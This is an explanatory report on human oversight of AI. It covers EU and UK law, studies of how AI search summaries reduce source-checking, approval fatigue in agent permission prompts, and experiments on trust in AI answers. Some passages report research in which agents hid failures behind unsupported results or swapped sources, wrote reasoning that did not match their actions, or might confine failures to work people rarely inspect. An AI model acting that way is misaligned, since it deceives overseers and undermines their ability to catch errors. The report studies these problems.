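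A tool like Nevada's would very probably be high-risk under these EU rules, because it recommends whether someone should receive a benefit. The Commission would also assess its transcription, legal research and drafting together. Freshfields, a law firm, reads the draft guidelines as exempting only genuinely separable components. But a company that sold only a summariser could argue that the summariser performs a preparatory task. That gives vendors a reason to sell summarisers alone, and omissions are hardest to notice in summaries.

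On a strict reading, the exemption should not apply when caseworkers use a summary in place of the file, because the summary then materially influences their decisions. But whether they use it that way depends on the office's workloads and habits, and the provider has to make its assessment before the office starts using the tool.

### General chat assistants and search summaries

Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so a general chat assistant or an AI summary above search results usually falls outside the high-risk category, whatever people learn from it. IAPP contrasts a chat interface that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. An official who pastes a claimant's file into a general assistant gets much the same summary as from a specialised product, but without the safeguards of Article 14 of the Act. If her employer changes the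 assistant's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the employer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists internal assistants for properly trained staff as an exception. Readers learn from a disclosure notice that AI wrote the answer, but not which pages the system left out, which was the problem with the search systems that Huang and colleagues compared.

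A duty of AI literacy applies more widely, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The European Union says it made the change because the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular. The Act assigns no overseer to someone who looks up her benefit rights in a search engine at home, so she has to check the answer herself.

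### Data protection law and the person who really decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

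Organisations could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody sign them. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines they revised in 2018, which are not binding law. Under the guidelines, oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the person doing it must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This last requirement comes closer to covering information sources than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act. A caseworker who reads one page of a twenty-document file has not met it, even if she has good reasons for agreeing with that page.

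In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The case began when a bank refused a loan to an applicant who had been scored by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but the agency gave only a general outline and treated the rest as a trade secret. The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

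The Court was worried about a gap in protection. The person in the loop at the bank could not explain the score, while SCHUFA, which could, said it had decided nothing. Without the ruling, the applicant would have had nobody to turn to. The same gap exists when a caseworker signs a refusal based on a summary and cannot say what the summary left out.

The Court's ruling concerned contracts and a probability value about a person's future payments, so it does not establish that an AI summary can also be a decision. A tool that recommends a refusal resembles a score fairly closely, at least if officials nearly always follow it. A summary without a recommendation is less similar, because the official still has to draw a conclusion from it. Courts would have to extend the reasoning to cover AI summaries, and they may not.

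Britain has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also allows solely automated decisions in more situations than before, as long as the person is told, can make representations, can obtain human intervention and can contest the outcome. Limits remain tighter for decisions involving sensitive data, such as health or religion. Parliament did not define "meaningful" any further, but ministers may issue regulations on it. A Home Office caseworker deciding an asylum claim is surely meaningfully involved if she reads the whole interview transcript, but this is much less certain if she reads only the AI summary.

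California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making are more specific about what counts as human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, have the authority to change the decision, and analyse both the output and any other information relevant to the decision. If any of these is missing, the technology counts as having substantially replaced human decision-making, and the business must give people notices and certain rights to opt out. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

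As written, this comes very close to a duty to check sources, and the caseworker with the one-page summary would fail it. But the regulations cover businesses that decide about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so they would not apply to a state agency like Nevada's, even one in California. A reviewer can also analyse other relevant information only if she knows it exists, so the problem of the letter that nobody mentioned remains.

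### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from various countries. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them depend on people reliably judging when an algorithm is wrong and correcting it, which, according to the available research, people mostly can't do.

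Green also claims that the duty does harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that would struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm can point to the official who reviews its output, and so avoid debate about whether to use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the official can take the blame instead of the vendor and the managers who bought the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

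Some of the EDPS's cases fit this account. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsuitable cancer treatments, and its makers relied on doctors to catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system, either one designed to reduce bias or one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so legislators cannot count on such reviewers to remove discrimination.

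Corrêa and colleagues accept that overseers may rely too much on the system, or lack time and knowledge, but still defend the duty because they consider the extra safeguard better than none, at least from a regulator's point of view. This is persuasive if the system will be used with or without oversight, but it does not answer Green's objection in cases where the system is approved because oversight was promised.

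Corrêa and colleagues' argument from accountability is harder to separate from Green's. An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't compensate anyone or be deterred by a penalty. Corrêa and colleagues count it as an advantage that a human overseer makes liability easier to assign, while Green sees that overseer as a scapegoat. Under Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility, which of them is right about a particular official depends on what she could have known and changed. It is fair to hold a referee responsible for ignoring a letter on her desk, but blaming the caseworker for a letter that the software left out mainly protects the people who chose the software and set her workload.

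They also argue that people bring empathy. A teacher who sees a student failing can talk to her, learn that she has an undiagnosed condition or has to look after siblings, and adjust the assessment. Software that applies a fixed standard would just record the failure. The example is convincing, but it depends on the teacher learning something from the conversation that the marks don't show. If she had only a summary of the student's results, she wouldn't know about the circumstances that call for empathy. An overseer needs access to sources as much for empathy as for finding errors.

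Article 14 of the AI Act partly addresses Green's criticism. It directs oversight in particular at risks that remain after a system meets the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, data quality and risk management, so a provider can't lawfully offer a reviewer as a substitute for a sound system. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to policies where human review is the only safeguard. Green proposes that agencies be required to show in advance, with evidence, that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval. The Act requires a good deal of documentation from providers, but Articles 14 and 26 don't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches.

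### What the supervisors advise

The EDPS says its paper is not a legal interpretation, and on several points the paper goes beyond what the law clearly requires. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to presume that the process is automated and to supervise it accordingly. One of its examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score. Under the EDPS's presumption, the police force could not have treated the officers' formal authority as proof that they were deciding.

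Much of the rest of the advice is for the organisation, which needs to give reviewers enough time, include cases where the system failed in their training, and let them override the system without fearing the consequences. When a reviewer misses something, the EDPS recommends investigating alerts, procedures and interfaces before asking why the reviewer didn't stop it. This recommendation directly addresses the worry about scapegoats. The EDPS also suggests that two people review critical decisions, either one after the other or in parallel without seeing each other's verdict. Parallel review better guards against the second person simply agreeing with the first.

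The EDPS also recommends regular external audits. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure is a reason to investigate, but an auditor also has to know which recommendations were wrong to judge whether officers catch the system's mistakes. If the system were right 95 per cent of the time, officers who corrected every mistake would produce the same figure as officers who overrode it at random in one case out of twenty.

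Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 14. It recommends that the system log both the action it proposed and the one the responsible person finally took, which would help to supply such data. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends a human in the loop and advises against relying on later review, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. It also proposes training that ends in an assessment, and exercises with deliberate errors before a system goes live.

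AESIA's main medical example shows how easily even careful guidance can overlook information sources. In the example, an insulin pump's faulty sensor misreads a patient's blood, so the AI system proposes the wrong dose. AESIA's remedy is to have a doctor validate every dose against the patient's blood values. But the system collects those values with the same sensor. If the false reading looks plausible, the proposed dose will match it, and the doctor will approve the dose unless she orders a separate blood test.

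## By what steps do people drop out of an information workflow?

The doctor in AESIA's example approves a dose based on a reading she can't check. Office workers can gradually end up in the same position, as each new tool saves them time by taking over another part of finding things out.

Suppose a purchasing officer has to find out whether a supplier is under sanctions. No government's sanctions list names the supplier, but a sanctioned businessman bought 60 per cent of it last spring, and the United States generally extends its sanctions to companies at least half owned by sanctioned people. The sale appears in a company register and in a short article in a local newspaper. The officer could look for the answer in five ways, which differ in how much the software does before she sees anything.

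| Arrangement | What the system chooses | What the person sees | What check remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of links | Which pages appear, and in what order | Titles and short extracts from about ten pages | Reading any of the pages in the original |
| AI summary above the links | Also which pages to summarise, and how to word the answer | A paragraph with a few source links, and the ordinary results below it | Opening the cited pages or scrolling down |
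| Chat answer with citations | Also the search terms | An answer with citations, and no list of other results | Opening the cited pages or asking again |
| Research agent's report | Also the sub-questions, the number of searches and when to stop | Several pages with dozens of references | Sampling the references, or reading the agent's log if there is one |
| Agent that passes its finding to another system | Also what to pass on, and when to involve a person | One line and a button | Judging whether the request looks normal |

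All five would satisfy a policy that requires a human in the loop, because no order goes out until a person agrees to it.

### Links and summaries

With a list of links, the officer opens the official sanctions lists, types in the supplier's name and finds nothing. She learns about the new owner only if she also notices the newspaper article further down the page. With an AI summary, she sees straight away that the supplier is not on the American, European or British list. This is true, and it leaves her little reason to scroll down to the article.

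Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) has the best-known figures on how often people open sources. The study tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025 and recorded what they did after each Google search. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits, although 88 per cent of summaries cited at least three sources. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 per cent for pages without one.

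These figures alone don't prove that summaries put people off clicking, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others. In the same data, 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word produced a summary, but only 8 per cent of one- or two-word searches did. Someone who types the name of a shop usually means to visit its website, while someone who asks a question may want only a fact. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the data with a statistical model that accounts for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. People still clicked less when a summary was present, and for a short search the odds of a click were roughly half as high. The researchers don't claim that the summaries caused the difference. They also had to rerun the searches in April to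 find out which ones produced a summary, so they will have misclassified some pages that had changed since March.

A field experiment provides better evidence of cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited US desktop users to install a browser extension for two weeks and randomly assigned them to groups. Google looked as usual for 396 people. For another 374, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for those who had it removed. The share of these searches that led to no outside click was 72 per cent with the overview and 54 per cent without it.

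The two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search) on searches that triggered no overview, where the extension changed nothing. The fall in clicks came almost entirely from searches where the overview appeared at the top of the page. In a later article on the experiment, Agarwal and Sen revised their estimate of the fall from 38 to 39.8 per cent and reported that links inside the overviews supplied only about 8 per cent of all clicks. Their participants clicked much more often than Pew Research Center's, probably because the experiment selected active desktop users and counted every outside click, not just the next page visited.

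More than 95 per cent of people in both groups noticed no change in Google or weren't sure whether it had changed, and the groups were equally satisfied with their searches. So although people open fewer sources when an answer appears above them, they don't seem to decide to do so.

People did little checking in ordinary search either. When the extension hid an overview from the top of the page, the first result drew 0.23 clicks per search, and each position from the fourth down drew 0.03 or fewer. The purchasing officer would probably have missed a newspaper article in seventh place even without an overview. Many clicks also have nothing to do with checking, and many searches need no click. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68 per cent of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website,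 but some of those searches will have been for simple facts, such as the time in Tokyo.

A randomised experiment on the Washington Post's website had a more encouraging result. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the experiment, which involved 37,561 readers in autumn 2024. Some readers saw an AI answer, with links to up to five Post articles, above the usual search results. In this group, the share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result was 21 percentage points lower, but the share followed by a click on a cited article was 14 points higher. The group opened 18 per cent fewer articles per search but searched 29 per cent more often, so it opened about 6 per cent more articles per reader.

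That suits a newspaper, and it shows that people will follow citations in the right setting. But the number of articles opened per search fell, and that number matters more for someone checking a particular answer. People also visit a newspaper's website to read articles, whereas a purchasing officer mostly wants a yes-or-no answer.

### Chat answers and research agents

When the officer asks a chat assistant, it writes its own search terms, reads some pages and replies with citations. She no longer scrolls through a page of results. If the assistant searched for the supplier's name and "sanctions", it may never have looked for the owner. The citations link to the official lists, and opening them will only confirm what she has already read. She could ask a follow-up question about ownership, but she has to think of it herself.

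Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of search. This group made 0.36 outside clicks per session, compared with 0.52 per search in the ordinary Google group, even though a session could include several questions. They clicked no outside links in 70 per cent of sessions. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many people in the group left early, and some installed other extensions to get ordinary Google back. Those who remained probably minded AI Mode less than those who left.

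People may not check an AI system's references even when they are asked to judge its answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine conversational AI systems to answer questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and then assess the accuracy of each answer. The students received no instructions about references, and they often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of reference use, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. The students' average satisfaction scores were above four out of five for most systems.

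A sample of twelve is far too small to rank the systems, and companies have since replaced the July 2025 versions that the students used. Tracking mouse movements also misses references that someone reads without moving the mouse over them. The students may have already known why leaves change colour and so not needed a source. Still, judging accuracy was their only task, and an officer who looks up a supplier between two meetings has less reason than they did to click on a source.

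The systems also gave users very different numbers of references to check. Over thirty test questions, DeepSeek averaged 2.1 references per answer, ChatGPT 9.5 and Claude exactly 10. Some of the references Ouyang and Narechania examined were fabricated or led to dead pages, which a reader would discover only by clicking.

A research agent does much more work than a chat assistant. It divides the officer's question into smaller ones, searches on each, follows some leads, drops others and decides when it has enough information. It is therefore more likely to look into ownership, and it may well read forty pages where the officer would have read two. If it finds the new owner, she is much better off than with a list of links.

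But suppose the company register fails to load. The agent drops that lead and reports, "No sanctioned owners were identified." The officer can't tell whether the agent read the register and found no sanctioned owner or never read it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that ran into obstacles concealed their failures, for example by giving unsupported results or substituting another source for one they could not reach. They also cite evidence that an agent's written reasoning may not match what drove its actions, so a log of that reasoning may not show the officer what happened.

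Checking the whole report is also slow. If it has sixty references, and each takes the 31 seconds that Guan's annotators needed to check a claim against a whole document, the officer would need 31 minutes. As with the missing doctor's letter, she still wouldn't find the gap by checking the references. To find it, she would have to know where someone investigating a supplier should look.

### A line on an approval screen

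When an agent passes its finding to another system, often nobody reads the report. For example, the agent sends the purchasing system only the value "clear" for the sanctions check. The purchasing system prepares an order and requests approval, perhaps from a finance manager who never asked about sanctions. She has the authority to refuse, but her screen shows only a supplier, a price and the word "clear". It doesn't show that the "clear" result came from a page that failed to load, so she has no more reason to question this order than any other on her list.

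People who receive many approval requests, nearly all of them harmless, stop paying close attention. This is called *approval fatigue*. Some of the most detailed figures on it come from software development. In Claude Code, an AI agent writes and runs code, and in manual mode it asks the user's permission before many of its actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

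That rate is weak evidence by itself, since most of the commands are harmless. A test with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

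Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing human approval with an automated check as the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. People who click quickly may also account for some of the fall during sessions, because they reach fifty requests sooner and so make up more of the people measured at that point. But even a much better rate would be poor for a safeguard. The finance manager's task is also harder in one respect, because the sanctioned owner does not appear anywhere on her screen, whereas the testers could see the dangerous command in the request.

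The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A user may reject a plan because she wants something different rather than because she has spotted a danger, but she has evidently read it. So a high approval rate for small requests doesn't mean that people have stopped caring about the work. Being asked dozens or hundreds of times a day seems to be a large part of the problem.

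Many people respond to permission prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic's figures, 62 per cent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or future prompts about running commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users have moved from in the loop to on the loop, or out of it, without any change in policy.

### Volume, double roles and AI that checks AI

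Managers decide how many items one person reviews, and AI tools tend to raise the number. A reviewer who handles 50 items in a 480-minute working day has 9.6 minutes for each. If the number rises to 500 and no reviewers are added, she has about 58 seconds for each.

Suppose that one item in fifty contains an error and that a reviewer who spends 9.6 minutes checking an item finds 80 per cent of errors. With 50 items a day, she checks them all, meets one error on average and misses 0.2. With 500 items a day, there are ten errors on average. If she still spends 9.6 minutes on each check, she gets through only a tenth of the items, so she finds 0.8 errors and misses 9.2. Her catch rate falls from 80 to 8 per cent and 46 times as many errors get past her, even though she works as hard as before.

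She could instead spend 58 seconds on every item. That would be better if a quick look found more than 8 per cent of errors, which is likely for wrong dates or garbled names. It is unlikely for mistakes about who the supplier's new owner is, because 58 seconds is barely enough to open a company register.

Many companies are adding AI agents before they have worked out how to supervise them. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* cites a Deloitte report in which 74 per cent of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 21 per cent of respondents said they had a mature model for governing them. Dan Leiva, who advises companies on AI, told TechTarget that firms often name a human in the loop without giving that person the authority to stop anything, which he compared to having people sign a form that nobody reads.

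Agents also merge two roles that organisations used to separate. Traditionally, the purchasing officer wanted the deal and a compliance officer checked it, but someone who works with an agent has to do both. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users pursue their own goals with the agent's help while also granting it permissions, judging whether its output is accurate and foreseeing what could go wrong. Stopping the agent delays the user's own work. Companies that sell chat assistants already give users the checking role by warning them that the system can make mistakes and telling them to check important information. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the products contain almost nothing to help users do this.

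A company with too much to review may use software for the reviewing too. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, told TechTarget that people there must sign off on certain transactions, but that the company delegates more to its agents as it comes to trust them. In some cases, one agent checks another's work and decides whether a person needs to look.

This can help the reviewer find more errors. Suppose software flags 50 of her 500 items, and those 50 contain seven of the ten errors. She can give each flagged item 9.6 minutes and will find 5.6 errors on average, seven times as many as when she picked items at random. But nobody sees the other three errors, which the software couldn't recognise.

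In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It let 116 through, and the testers had refused only six of those. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the share blocked to just under 90 per cent. A person who saw fewer requests might do better than these testers, but if she sees only the commands the software flags, she won't see the dangerous ones it misses.

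The result for commands may not apply to information. A program can often recognise a dangerous command from its text and the state of the system it would run on. The checking agent has to look somewhere the research agent did not to recognise that a supplier's owner is missing from a report. If both agents consult the same sanctions lists, the checking agent will confirm the research agent's mistake, and the finance manager will see that two systems have cleared the supplier.

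### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Lack of time and information would hamper even a highly skilled reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires.

According to this argument, an overseer needs critical judgement, knowledge of the subject, and an understanding of what the system is doing. Working with agents gives her fewer chances to use any of these, because she gathers less evidence herself and spends more time watching. This makes her less able to step in. If she is tired or detached, she also approves quickly and accepts the system's reasons because they are well written.

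Her approvals can then affect the agent, as a referee's signature on a bad draft could affect Nevada's tool. Developers often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object. If a careless approval counts as a success, training will favour whatever gets approved easily, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that people can skim. These outputs make it even easier for the next overseer to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what people rarely inspect could confine its failures to those parts of its work.

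*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment. It relies on earlier research, and some parts of its argument have much more support than others. Earlier studies provide fairly direct evidence of automation bias. They also show that people use poor shortcuts to judge AI output, such as how polished an answer is, and experiments have tested how polish affects checking. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

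The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. It includes research on skill loss, developers' accounts of how dull their work has become, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. Mitchell and colleagues call that study initial evidence, but writing an essay with AI differs from overseeing it. The difference hardly matters for a purchasing officer who both uses and oversees the system, but a compliance officer who still investigates suppliers herself may lose little by also reviewing an agent's reports.

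The fall in refusals during Anthropic's coding sessions fits the claim that people tire as they approve requests, but the figures don't show whether the testers would have been fully alert again the next morning. Rest can cure fatigue, but someone who has lost the ability to do a task, such as reading a company register, needs practice.

The idea that careless approvals lead to smoother agents is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. Several of its steps are plausible. Developers do use feedback in training, and the paper cites research in which users preferred models that agreed with them too readily. But demonstrating the loop would require showing that an agent's output became easier to skim because the people approving it had stopped reading closely. Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing changes in an agent's style with signs of fatigue in its users,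 and they present this as a new idea, so probably no one has demonstrated the loop yet.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues also answer is that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while the user of an agent has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are improving so quickly. The contrast with search engines is weaker now that Google puts an answer above the documents. People in Agarwal and Sen's experiment adapted to that change by opening fewer pages, which doesn't help oversight.

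Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that overseers mainly need better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs. But they point out that users rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong or increase trust where it isn't deserved, and that no interface can fix a fatiguing schedule. Even if a complete log showed that the company register had failed to load, the reviewer with 500 items would have only 58 seconds to find the entry.

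Mitchell and colleagues reject the most ambitious objection, that alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that systems serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They also reject the idea that training on users' ratings can replace oversight, because users prefer fluent, confident answers even when those answers discourage checking. They would accept a role for approvals only if developers audited them against an independent measure of oversight quality.

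This reply is persuasive for systems that learn from approvals, but less so where a developer can measure errors directly, as Anthropic did by planting commands it knew to be dangerous. A company could test its sanctions agent in the same way, using suppliers whose owners a person had already looked up in the register.

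## Do people check less when an AI answer looks authoritative?

The research agent's report on the supplier has clear headings, a confident summary and sixty references, and nothing in it shows that the company register failed to load. The purchasing officer might check such a report less than a rough one, but the evidence for this is mixed. Signs of authority often make people trust AI answers more, and sometimes lead them to accept more wrong ones, but researchers have rarely shown that these signs make people check less. How much someone checks seems to depend more on the person than on how the answer looks.

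This question is hard to answer partly because researchers have measured different things. Some asked people how much they trusted an answer, or whether they would check it. Others recorded whether people opened a source, or whether they ended up with the right answer. These measures can support opposite conclusions. For example, references may make a reader trust an answer more and also lead them to open one.

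### Polish

Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 conversations with its assistant, Claude, during one week in January 2026. For each conversation, an AI model recorded whether the user did any of eleven things that the company associates with skilled use, such as stating a goal clearly or checking a fact. Anthropic calls the result the AI Fluency Index.

In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an *artifact*, which is a finished product such as a document, an app or a piece of code. The share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower with artifacts than without, and the share in which they questioned Claude's reasoning was 3.1 points lower. The largest drop, 5.2 points, was in the share in which they pointed out missing context, the same kind of error as the missing doctor's letter.

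These users were still engaged in the work. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to go back and refine the result. Across the whole sample, users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they refined the result as in those where they accepted the first answer. But they questioned artifacts less even though they refined them more, which is the opposite of what one would expect from that pattern.

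Anthropic suggests that people may question a document less because it looks finished, but it also gives two other explanations. Someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone who wants a legal analysis. People may also check their artifacts outside the chat, where the researchers could not see it, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The figures are only correlations, and artifacts differ from ordinary answers in much more than polish. A better test would give people the same content in a rough or polished version and compare how many looked anything up.

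### Explanations and citations

Most AI answers include a few supporting sentences, and many also include links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the two in an experiment with 308 US adults, which measured ratings related to trust, clicks and accuracy.

Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the web themselves and chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had got right, so most participants had to follow Theta, open a link or guess.

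| What came with Theta's answer | Participants who agreed when it was right | Participants who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what one would want. But when an answer came with both, as it usually does in commercial products that cite sources, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it came with neither. (People who saw a bare answer agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because, with questions this hard, the wrong answer tended to sound more plausible.)

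The effect on checking was weaker. Participants opened a link for about 28 per cent of answers without an explanation and 22 to 25 per cent of those with one. This fits the idea that a well-supported answer discourages checking, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086). Checking varied far more from person to person. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them.

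Kim and colleagues had made sure that the sources were real and relevant, but opening a link often didn't help. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link got the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. Out of every hundred wrong answers that came with links, people opened a link for 25 and rejected about 9 of those answers. They rejected another 18 without opening a link. With only two possible answers, people could be right by guessing, so the fall in wrong answers accepted doesn't measure how many errors they found by checking.

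People also missed errors they could have caught by reading the explanation closely, without opening a source. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Participants still agreed with 70 per cent of the answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83 per cent of the wrong answers with consistent ones.

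Links look less helpful in a much larger experiment. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed texts from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The texts covered nine subjects, such as whether gun control reduces crime. Participants rated how accurate, complete and trustworthy each text seemed, and whether they would share it with a friend. References increased trust and willingness to share about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid.

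The two results are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. Li and Aral measured how trustworthy a text seemed, not whether people could tell a right answer from a wrong one. The two experiments agree on attitudes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links raised participants' confidence in their own final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, even when Theta was wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that good links can improve the answers people give. A reader who sees links but doesn't open them is reassured without having checked the answer. Opening a link may lead her to a correction, but only if the page is real and relevant to the question.

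Li and Aral also recorded behaviour, and found that people clicked more and spent longer on the results when AI answers had references, partly, no doubt, because there was more to click on. This runs against the common worry that people check less when an answer looks authoritative, since the references also made the answers seem more trustworthy. But people trusted invented references as much as real ones, which suggests that few examined them closely, or that a dead link didn't bother those who did.

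### Warnings and marks of doubt

If looking authoritative discourages checking, a warning should encourage it. An experiment with 1,417 people in Germany tested whether disclaimers on AI answers have this effect. Participants saw AI answers to political questions about the 2024 European elections and said whether they intended to verify them, but the experiment did not measure whether they actually did. The researchers used a *conjoint experiment*, in which they varied the disclaimer, the cited sources, the topic and whether the content was true all at once to estimate the effect of each.

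People were no more likely to choose to verify an answer when it came with a disclaimer or cited sources than when it had neither. Highly credible sources made them less likely to verify it, regardless of how much they trusted the sources. This is probably the most direct evidence that people check less when an answer looks authoritative. The answer's topic and whether it was true also affected their choice, and people were more likely to want to verify an answer they already doubted.

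Skipping the check can be sensible when the cited source is good. If a respected newspaper did report a candidate's position, the reader may gain little by looking further. But the newspaper's reputation is a reason to trust only what it published, and the AI system may have misread the article, as sometimes happened in Guan's tests.

Other trials of warnings have also been disappointing. Blanchard and colleagues describe one in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no effect on how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another trial, with 400 participants, a permanent disclaimer reduced reliance on wrong answers in some conditions but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. People who become warier of every answer will also reject some correct ones, so relying less on the AI is not always an improvement.

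One reason may be that general warnings tell people what they already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people across the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2 per cent said it never does. When respondents marked up sample notices, they liked being told to double-check a result and disliked being reminded that AI gets things wrong. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which has its own reasons to prefer gentle wording, and a notice can be useful even if people dislike it. But the responses fit other evidence that lack of awareness isn't why people fail to check for errors.

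An AI system can also mark the passages it is unsure of. Li and Aral tested this by colouring text according to the system's confidence. Highlighting lowered trust, even when it marked confident passages in green as well as uncertain ones in orange. It also led people to click less and spend less time on the results, whereas a designer would hope that people check more when an answer looks less authoritative. Perhaps they decided that a doubtful answer wasn't worth their time, which would have protected them from some errors without their verifying anything.

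### Tone and personal habit

Besides clicking on a link, people can check an answer by running a search, asking another chatbot or going to a website they know. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded these checks with a browser extension that logged the pages people visited while answering questions.

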